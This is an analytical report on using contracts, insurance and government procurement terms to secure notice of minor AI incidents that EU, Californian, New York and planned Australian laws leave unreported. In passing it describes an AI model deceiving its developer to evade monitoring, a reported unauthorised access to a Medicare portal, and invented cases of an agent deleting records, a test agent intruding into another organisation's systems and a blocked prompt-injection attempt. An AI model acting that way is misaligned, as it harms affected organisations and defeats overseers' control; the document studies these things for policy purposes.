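# Contracts, insurance and procurement terms as a route to disclosure of AI incidents below legal reporting thresholds

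## What AI incident laws require to be reported, and what they leave out

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or could have caused it. Examples include a chatbot telling a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and a fault that an engineer catches before it causes harm. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report some of these incidents to a public authority. The laws cover only severe incidents, such as those that cause a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave out many less serious ones.

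A statute's legal threshold is the severity at which it makes an incident reportable. A lesser incident is an AI incident that no statute requires anyone to report. Whether an incident counts as lesser depends on where and when it happens, since the same event can be reportable in Milan but not in Sacramento. A lesser incident may still be expensive for whoever suffers it. Many are near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation and some other industries have long collected reports of near misses through their own systems.

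Notification of an incident means telling a particular party, such as a customer, an insurer or the official who manages a government contract, while public disclosure means making the incident known to anyone who looks. A vendor that emails its customer about an incident under a confidentiality agreement has notified the customer but has not disclosed the incident publicly.

Vendor agreements, insurance policies and government purchasing terms could require companies to report AI incidents too minor for any statute to cover. Lawyers and economists call this private ordering, in which parties set rules for themselves by contract instead of having a legislature or regulator set them. How much these contracts could add depends on which incidents the statutes already cover.

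### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties, and both turn on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the Act defines it as an incident or malfunction in an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
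- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The incident has to lead to one of these results, so the definition excludes near misses. The word "indirectly" widens the definition to cover harm that passes through a human decision, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong reading of a scan. The fundamental-rights item is the loosest of the four, because it requires no injury and the word "serious" does not appear in it.

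*Article 73* of the EU AI Act places a reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. These are companies that develop AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit or policing, or as a safety part of a regulated product, and market it under their own name. Under this article, medical device makers and providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

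It is unclear when Article 73 begins to bind. The original date was 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The firm says the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III. If those rules are postponed too, a regulator would struggle to enforce a duty on "providers of high-risk AI systems" before the test for high risk applies. The later dates are probably the better guide to when regulators will insist on reports, though a cautious provider would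 act on the earlier one.

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments into November. It is unclear whether a final version has followed, so the draft's interpretations of words like "indirectly" are best treated as provisional.

Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act does not set a deadline in days. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious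 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same cut-off and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", and both define it in the same four ways:

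- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

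"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

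Under California's law, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth, deception of the developer, can be a near miss, but only if the developer finds that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This narrow scope was deliberate. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists, among the amendments to the bill, one that limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". New York moved in the same direction. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 required each "safety incident" to be reported to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), and the term covered some harmless events if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought key definitions into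 line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Few companies are subject to these laws. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The list may have grown since, but a firm that builds a customer-service agent on another company's model has no duty under either law, whatever its agent does. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

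### A threshold still being drawn in Australia

Australia has no AI incident statute yet. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would require frontier AI companies to notify the government of incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to impose penalties. The announcement came with the results of a review that the government commissioned after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal.

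The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), is more tentative than the announcement. It recommends that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour is AI conduct that departs from what the developers intended, and it need not hurt anyone. A law with that wording would cover incidents far below the European and American thresholds.

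Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on a site that follows AI agents' misconduct, describes a separate recommendation on near misses. It proposes that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of them, such as legal protection for those who come forward. The model is Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts what agencies may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Such protection makes reporting safer but does not require it.

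The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 but, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), has set no date. When a reporter asked whether the incident behind the review would have breached the new law, Albanese did not answer directly. The government has not yet decided how severe an incident must be to require a report, or how soon it must be reported.

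### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading; perhaps December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
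| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2027 |
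| Australia (planned) | "Rapidly"; no figure yet | Australian government | Not yet law |

The provisions in the table require developers to report incidents to public bodies, but not to their customers. These reports don't necessarily become public, and California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws. In those states, the public can expect only an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information, the first due on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. People who use a product may therefore not learn of an incident even when the law requires the developer to report it.

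### Five test cases

Five invented incidents, all of them modest, make it possible to check where each threshold falls.

- **A, the weakened update.** A vendor releases a new version of its model, and the update turns out to have loosened the model's safety limits. Nobody knows of any harm.
- **B, the deleted records.** A vendor's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a customer's records. Staff restore them the same day.
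- **C, the false references.** An AI assistant puts citations to non-existent works into a report that a consultancy delivers to a government client.
- **D, the blocked hijack.** An attacker hides instructions in a document in the hope that an AI assistant will read them and obey. The vendor's defences stop the attempt.
- **E, the stray test agent.** During testing, a developer's agent enters the computer system of an organisation that is not its customer, and does little damage there.

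| Case | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California and New York | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | Possibly |
| B | Doubtful | Unlikely | No | Possibly |
| C | Very unlikely | No | No | Unlikely |
| D | No | No | No | Voluntary at most |
| E | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not, unless the agent deceived its developer | Probably |

The weakened update (A) is below every current reporting threshold. It has caused no harm, so it is not a serious incident under European rules. The only American category that can apply without harm requires the model to have deceived its developer, which this one has not done. California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a substantially modified model, but does not require it to announce two weeks later that the release went wrong. In Australia, whether the update was reportable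 would depend on whether "misaligned behaviour" includes a model becoming too compliant with its users.

For the deleted records (B), most of the doubt concerns EU law. The records were recovered the same day, so any disruption was reversible and "serious harm to property" would be hard to argue. If the records contained personal data and the agent was part of a high-risk system, a lawyer could argue that the deletion infringed an obligation covered by Article 3(49), because data-protection law protects a fundamental right. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer of a breach without undue delay, even when the risk is too low for a report to the regulator. B is therefore a lesser incident only if the records are non-personal, such as stock lists. In California and New York, "property" includes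 intangible property, so lost records could count towards the damage, but they would have to be worth more than $1 billion.

The false references (C) embarrass the consultancy and may cost the client money, but no statute on the list treats either as a reportable harm. A tool that drafts reports is not ordinarily a high-risk system. If officials relied on the report to cut somebody's benefits, one could try to argue that the tool "indirectly" caused harm, but the causal chain would be long. The blocked hijack (D) is a near miss with no consequences, and only the Australian recommendation on near misses comes close to covering it.

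The stray test agent (E) is the hardest case. Article 73 covers systems on the EU market, which usually excludes an agent still in testing. Article 55 could apply if the agent runs on a model already on sale, but the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before release, and little damage is unlikely to count as "serious harm". A developer that has signed the code of practice might still have to report within five days if the intrusion counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

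The agent may well have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the acts listed in the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk. But the harm was too small on the natural reading of the laws, under which a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the harm passes 50 people or $1 billion, although the phrase "harm resulting from" has no minimum of its own. The episode could also be reportable if the agent hid its steps from the developer's monitoring in a test that wasn't designed to provoke concealment. The developer would then make the first judgement on whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send both states a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The episode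 might appear in that summary, but confidentially and well after the event. The organisation whose system the agent entered has no right to see the incident report or the summary.

### The parts of a notification clause

A contract can require notice of any of the five. Whether a clause does so depends on six of its parts, most of which have counterparts in the statutes.

The trigger is the event that starts the duty to report. A clause triggered by "any unauthorised action by an agent in the customer's systems" would cover the deleted records, but one triggered by "a confirmed breach of personal data" would not if the records were stock lists. Neither clause would cover the weakened update, because the trigger would have to mention the model's safeguards.

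A reporting clock has both a length and a starting point, and the starting point can matter more. Suppose an engineer sees an alert on the 1st of the month, and an internal review concludes on the 9th that the agent deleted the records. A 72-hour clock runs out on the 4th if it starts with the alert, but on the 12th if it starts with the review's conclusion. In the second case, a vendor could avoid starting the clock by never finishing its review. New York's drafters addressed this by adding an alternative start, when the developer has learned enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under Article 73, the outer limit runs, where applicable, from the day the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider is not yet aware of it.

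The recipient is the customer, insurer or contracting officer who must be notified. Contract terms don't help the organisation that the stray test agent entered, because it has no contract with the developer. Confidentiality terms also belong under this heading because they determine whether the recipient may tell anyone else, and so whether notification can lead to public disclosure.

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A customer would want more practical details, such as which of its records the agent accessed or changed and whether the fault is still active. A company that reports quickly may not yet have all the facts, so all three statutes with fixed deadlines let it report early and supplement or amend the report later.

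The recipient's remedies for late or missing notice are to claim damages, withhold payment, end the contract or, for an insurer, refuse the claim. Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over a violation, so a customer that wants its own remedy for late notice must rely mainly on its contract.

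The last part is flow-down, a contractor's duty to put the same clause into its contracts with its own suppliers. Many AI products involve at least two companies, a software firm that deals with the customer and a developer that supplies the model. When the update weakens the model, the developer is likely to know first. If the software firm has promised to pass on every incident it learns of but has no matching promise from the developer, it may never learn of the problem, and the customer may not be told even though the firm has kept its promise.

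## Economic theory of when a vendor reports

According to a well-known economic argument, vendors would report lesser incidents voluntarily, at least under ideal conditions, and customers would then not need notification clauses. AI incidents meet few of those conditions, so a clause has to make up for the missing ones.

### Silence as bad news

Economists call the argument "unravelling". *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples after the sale and enforce the label. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have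 written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabelled box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the full number.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version, in which a salesman knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds facts only if the buyer's estimate of quality will be at least as high as the truth. But a buyer who understands how salesmen behave is right on average. An estimate that is never below the truth and equals it on average must always equal it, so the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

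If AI vendors were like this, a customer that heard nothing would assume the worst and offer less. Vendors with small incidents would report them quickly to avoid being mistaken for vendors with large ones. Real markets seldom unravel so completely. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) take this as given and ask what explains it.

### Why the argument fails for AI incidents

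The most damaging problem is that a customer can't tell whether the vendor has anything to report. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom admitted that his own model goes further, since it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know whether a manager has news. If some managers have none, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one of them, so some bad news goes undisclosed.

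Most vendors have no AI incidents to report in most months, so a customer would expect even an honest vendor to be silent. Suppose that 100 vendors sell similar services. A customer would pay $1 million a year for a service with no incidents and $600,000 for one that has had an incident. Ten of the vendors have had one, but the customer doesn't know which. If all 100 stay silent, each service is worth $960,000 to the customer on average. If an affected vendor reports, the value of its service drops to $600,000, so it has a strong reason to stay silent. The other 90 would like to distinguish themselves, but they would have to prove that nothing happened, which is much harder than proving something the customer can inspect.

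A right to audit the vendor or read its agent's logs would help. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. In that model some news is worse than other news, so a firm with mildly bad news may disclose it to avoid suspicion of something worse. In the example of the 100 vendors, which has only two prices, an audit right would not be enough. If an auditor finds a hidden incident, the vendor's price falls to $600,000, the same as if it had reported, so it loses nothing by trying to hide the incident. The audit right would need to come with a penalty that leaves a vendor caught hiding an incident worse off than one that reported it.

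Unravelling also requires disclosure to be free. An incident report takes engineers' and lawyers' time and may prompt the customer to make a claim. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form that a coalition of US state and local governments asks AI vendors to fill in. They analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Legal risk, competition and weak incentives limited what vendors would share, and many vendors treated the form as marketing. The form covers the system in general rather than incidents, which vendors have even more reason to keep to themselves.

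Competitors may also learn from a report. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI. If it publishes a warning, a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratory publishes only if

*k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*,

where *k* is the direct cost of reporting, *b* the benefit to the laboratory, *x* the chance that the rival speeds up and *K* the laboratory's loss if it does. Advanced laboratories have more to lose (a higher *K*), so they withhold more often. Paying laboratories to report brings out more warnings but, over a wide range of payments, also makes the rival more likely to react to each one. The model concerns public warnings about capabilities, yet the same reasoning suggests that a vendor should find it cheaper to notify a customer in confidence than to tell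 everyone. A contract may therefore secure notification in cases where it could not secure public disclosure.

Finally, buyers have to be sceptical enough of a vendor's silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which players who could reveal or withhold information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players on the other side were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI customers rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what a vendor left out. They also have limited time to read what vendors send them. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable ones. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes similar behaviour in AI, where suppliers highlight good benchmark scores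 and under-report limitations and safety risks.

### When a clause makes reporting pay

A notification clause turns silence into a breach of contract. Whether that changes a vendor's behaviour depends, in the simplest model, on three quantities: the cost of reporting (*C*), the loss that the customer could recover from the vendor for the missing notice (*L*), and the chance that the customer discovers the incident anyway (*p*). A vendor that cares only about money stays silent when

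*p* × *L* < *C*.

A vendor is better off reporting when the chance of discovery exceeds *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of reporting and *L* is the recoverable loss. If reporting costs $500,000 and the recoverable loss is $5 million, the vendor should report when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10%.

| Situation | Recoverable loss | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|
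| No liability cap | $5 million | 10% |
| Contract caps liability at $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| Law triples damages, no cap | $15 million | about 3% |
| Near miss, customer lost nothing | $0 | Never |

Vendors often write liability caps into their contracts, which limit what one party can recover from the other. In this example, the cap makes silence the better choice for the vendor unless discovery is more likely than not. Tripled damages, which the US False Claims Act allows for some false claims on government money, make reporting more attractive.

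The bottom row matters most for lesser incidents. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, but the blocked hijack (D) causes no loss and the weakened update (A) causes no known loss. A customer that wants to hear about such events needs a remedy that doesn't depend on harm, such as a fixed payment for each missed notice or a right to end the contract.

The model leaves out the possibility that a report alerts the customer to a claim for the incident itself, on top of any claim for late notice. If that claim is worth $2 million and liability is uncapped, the vendor pays $2.5 million for certain if it reports, and $7 million if it stays silent and the incident is discovered. The chance of discovery at which reporting and silence have the same expected cost rises from 10% to about 36%.

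Reputation, by contrast, gives vendors more reason to report. Suppose the contract caps liability at $1 million, but a customer that discovered a cover-up would also cancel $3 million of renewals that an honest report would have saved. Without the extra claim, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 50% to 12.5%. The threat of losing renewals may do more than damages to keep vendors honest with the customers they most want to keep.

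The hardest number to estimate is the chance of discovery. *Damages and Materiality* (2024), a model of company disclosures to shareholders, finds that stronger legal sanctions can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to an earlier result of Dye's. It also points out that such models typically assume that courts eventually see what managers withheld, which is doubtful for AI incidents. A reader can look up the false references (C), but the blocked hijack may leave no trace outside the vendor's own logs. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the recoverable loss would have to exceed $50 million to justify a report that costs the vendor $500,000.

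A duty to report what it knows gives a vendor a reason to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) compares firms that must disclose what they learn about product risks with firms that may withhold it. For any given amount of information, consumers are better off if firms have to disclose it. But firms look for more information when they can withhold bad results, and this could make voluntary disclosure better overall. The paper's starting model assumes that firms are not liable for harm, so it doesn't carry over directly to a vendor with contractual liability. Still, a customer would be wise to require logging and monitoring as well as notice, because a vendor that only has to give notice may watch its agents less closely.

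### People outside the contract

Even a reporting clause that works perfectly does little to inform anyone outside the contract. Outsiders generally have no right to notice, and neither party gains anything by warning them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes the same imbalance in incident sharing generally, where the organisation that shares an incident bears the drawbacks, such as bad publicity, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it.

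In the example of the weakened update, suppose that 200 customers use the model and an early warning would save each of them $20,000. A public announcement would be worth $4 million in total. The one customer with a notification clause saves its $20,000 through a private email and would gain nothing more from publication, so it has no reason to pay a higher price for it. The other 199 could in principle negotiate their own clauses, an option not open to the organisation that the stray test agent entered (E). A customer may even prefer secrecy. The consultancy with the false references, for example, would probably rather its other clients didn't hear about them.

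Company filings to investors offer a rough test of how well disclosure to one audience serves everyone else. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings are public, but companies have to include only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings mentioned the type of risk involved for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, compared with 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

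The 67% overstates how open the companies are, because a company only had to mention a type of risk to be counted. The study also could not observe what each incident cost, so it can't show whether companies left out mainly low-cost harms or costly ones too. But the gap between 67% and 2% is what one would expect if companies disclose mainly the harms that could hurt them. A customer's contract is likely to cover even fewer harms, since a customer has less reason than an investor to care about harm the vendor does elsewhere.

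### Procurement as a form of regulation

Governments are unusual customers because they are supposed to act for the public as well as for themselves. A government could insist on terms that protect people outside the contract, including a requirement to publish incident reports. Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from this approach.

In *Procurement as AI Governance*, Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) argue for contracts that bind contractors in advance to make information available. Officials who use AI have to explain its decisions to critics and courts, but the contractors that built it often claim trade secrecy. Ben Dor and Coglianese expect vendors to adapt to such requirements, and think good practice could then spread through the industry. According to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), Coglianese has also argued that contracts let officials tailor restrictions to each AI tool. For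 incidents, one contract could require a report when records are deleted, and another when the tool produces false citations.

In *Acquiring Ethical AI*, Rubenstein (2021) proposes reforms at every stage of a purchase but concedes that procurement law "will not solve all the challenges of algorithmic governance". Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger point out that officials already make policy when they buy machine-learning tools and, according to *One Bad NOFO?*, want those officials to give reasons for their choices as other regulators do.

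Procurement is also fast. On 30 March 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order that uses the state's purchasing to influence AI vendors without waiting for a new statute, as Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) describes. Large buyers can influence vendors well beyond their own contracts. The Defense Department buys more technology than any other federal body, and Axios notes that its requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems.

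Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, makes the most detailed criticism of these agreements in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She argues that they bind only their signatories and lack the public deliberation behind a statute. Enforcement usually comes after the event, through disputes that can take months or years. In early 2026, after a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive used social media to announce changes to a Pentagon agreement, but outsiders could not judge the terms because they had not seen the full text.

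Much of that article concerns limits on what the government may do with AI, and the government is also the main interpreter of those limits. A notification clause binds the vendor, so the government has more ways to enforce it, such as withholding payment. The objection about public accountability still applies in full if the contract keeps the vendor's reports confidential.

According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that regulation by contract relies on a government's purchasing office to discipline both the vendor and the department that will use the AI, but the purchasing office normally works for that department. An official who receives an embarrassing incident report about a system the department chose may be reluctant to publish it.

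Bargaining power is uneven too. An article abstract circulated by the Law and Technology Workshop calls procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument", partly because state agencies have limited leverage, know less than the vendors and rely on generic templates. Federal agencies have more money to spend, but *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that federal contracts are only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' revenue. The article criticises a draft federal clause that would make the contractor responsible for every company behind its AI system. The contractor may be a small firm selling little more than an interface to a large developer's model. Tripled damages would give such a firm a strong reason to report incidents, but it could report only those it knew about. Tillipman would still keep incident reporting in a narrower version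 of the clause.

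## What cloud and AI vendors' contracts promise to tell customers

Most companies buy AI on terms the vendor wrote. In their standard contracts, AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell a customer when a security breach affects the customer's data. This promise is usually in a data processing agreement, the contract that governs how a vendor handles a customer's personal data. The vendors' notification clauses don't mention how a model behaves.

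The five texts differ in age and scope. AWS (2025) covers the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that AWS runs inside the EU. A general addendum, incorporated into AWS's *Service Terms*, covers its other customers. Microsoft (2025) took effect in April 2025 and has since been followed by newer editions, the latest in November 2026. The trigger had not changed by 5 May 2026, when The Language Firm's *The Vendor Language Brief · No. 002* (2026) quoted it. Sharp (2026), in *What “Data Incident” Actually Means in the Google Cloud Data Processing Addendum*, quoted the notification sentence from Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* on 28 April 2026. OpenAI's addendum (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) on 24 February 2025.

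| Vendor and date | Trigger: a breach of security affecting | Clock, from when the vendor becomes aware | Recipient | Stated exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 5 December 2025 | Customer data | "Without undue delay" | One or more of the customer's administrators, by any means AWS selects | Unsuccessful incidents |
| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | Any data the customer provides | "Promptly and without undue delay" | The customer, by any means Microsoft selects | None |
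| Google, as of 28 April 2026 | Customer data on systems Google controls | "Promptly and without undue delay" | The customer | None |
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | Personal data | "Without undue delay" | The customer | None |
| Anthropic, 24 February 2025 | Personal data | "Without undue delay", and within 48 hours | The customer, in writing | None |

AWS and Microsoft both make the customer solely responsible for keeping its contact details up to date. If the named administrator has left the company, the vendor can meet its duty by sending an email that nobody reads.

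The vendors also promise different amounts of detail. Google promises to describe the incident, the customer resources it affected, what Google is doing about it and what the customer should do. Anthropic will give the approximate number of people and records involved where reasonably possible. AWS will include what it is "able to disclose", taking account of restrictions such as confidentiality.

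### Wording borrowed from data protection law

The triggers resemble each other because they come from the GDPR. Article 28 requires a company that controls personal data to have a written contract with any vendor that processes the data for it, and the vendor must agree in that contract to help the customer meet its own duties after a breach. Article 33(2) requires the vendor to tell the customer of any personal data breach, however low the risk, "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" personal data. The vendors copied that phrase almost word for word. Google (2018) already used it in terms dated 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

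Article 33(2) is also the source of the contracts' vague deadlines. A customer must report a risky breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, but European regulators' guidance treats the customer as aware only once the vendor has told it. A vendor's delay therefore doesn't make the customer miss its own deadline, so the customer has less reason to insist on a fixed number of hours. Anthropic's 48-hour limit is the only fixed one among the five.

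Even a fixed deadline depends on when the vendor becomes "aware". According to an older Microsoft page on its professional services, the notification process begins when Microsoft declares that a breach has occurred, so an internal review could delay notification.

For AI incidents, the bigger difficulty is the phrase "breach of security". The GDPR's wording was meant for intruders, lost laptops and accidentally deleted files. A model can give dangerous advice or ignore an instruction while every password and firewall works as intended. Google and Anthropic narrow the phrase further by requiring a breach of their own security. Microsoft and OpenAI write only "a breach of security", and OpenAI's definition expressly includes data held by its subcontractors.

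The incident must also affect data the vendor holds. Microsoft's addendum applies only to processing in environments that Microsoft or its subcontractors control, and it excludes data that stays on the customer's premises. This condition made sense when cloud vendors mainly stored files. With an AI agent, however, the vendor often runs a model that acts on the customer's own email, code or databases.

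### The five test cases under standard terms

The deleted records (B) come closest to meeting the trigger. If the agent deletes them from the customer's own database, using a password the customer gave it, the loss occurs outside the vendor's systems and the standard clauses probably don't apply. If the records are in the vendor's cloud, the customer can point to an accidental loss of data, but the vendor may reply that an agent using permissions it was given has not breached security. European regulators count accidental deletion as a personal data breach, so the customer has the better argument if the records name people. If the records are stock lists, the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses don't apply, because both cover only personal data. Microsoft's clause covers everything the customer provides, so its customers have the strongest claim to notice.

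The weakened update (A) exposes no data. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires an email to the customer when an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", but this may not cover a model that refuses fewer requests, since such a model arguably does more than before. The agreement also lets a customer terminate if OpenAI materially weakens its security measures, as long as the customer gives notice within five business days of the update. It doesn't require OpenAI to announce the change, so the five days could pass before the customer knows about it. It is also doubtful that limits on what a model will say count as security measures.

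For the false references (C), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for checking outputs and require it to warn its own users that factual statements in them may be false. OpenAI likewise makes customers solely responsible for judging accuracy. Under either company's standard terms, the consultancy would have no right to be told that other customers had seen the same fault.

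The blocked hijack (D) falls outside all five triggers because no data was lost or exposed. AWS explicitly excludes any incident that results in no unauthorised access to customer data or to equipment holding it, giving port scans and failed log-ins as examples. Google's 2018 terms also excluded unsuccessful attempts. Google's current definition omits that sentence, but this probably makes no difference because a failed attempt doesn't lead to a loss. The organisation that the stray test agent (E) entered isn't a party to any of these contracts.

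### Remedies and secrecy

A vendor that breaks its promise to notify risks little money under these terms. AWS, Microsoft and Google set their liability caps in their main customer agreements rather than in their data addenda. OpenAI and Anthropic limit most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

| Vendor | Liability cap | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | In the main customer agreement | Audit reports are confidential |
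| Microsoft | In the main customer agreement | Audit reports are confidential |
| Google | In the main customer agreement | Parties agree confidentiality controls before an audit |
| OpenAI (May 2025 agreement) | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Audit reports are confidential; no public statement about the relationship without permission |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Covers anything the customer would reasonably understand to be confidential |

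The cap changes the earlier model's calculation of when reporting saves the vendor money. A customer that spends $200,000 a year can recover at most $200,000. If a report would cost the vendor $150,000, the vendor is financially better off reporting only when the chance of discovery is above 75%. Anthropic's terms also exclude indirect losses, with lost data as one example, so the customer with the deleted records might recover nothing. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement with one effective in January 2026, and a copy that ConductAtlas (2026) archived in August still excludes indirect damages. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services, the early versions in which new features often first appear.

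Deliberate concealment could cost a vendor more. The OpenAI agreement lifts the liability cap for wilful misconduct, and a customer could argue that hiding a known breach qualifies. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, but California law governs them for customers outside Europe and doesn't let a company limit liability for its own fraud.

AWS, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also state that notifying a customer is not an admission of fault. This slightly reduces the vendor's legal risk in reporting an incident, although the customer can still use the facts in the notice.

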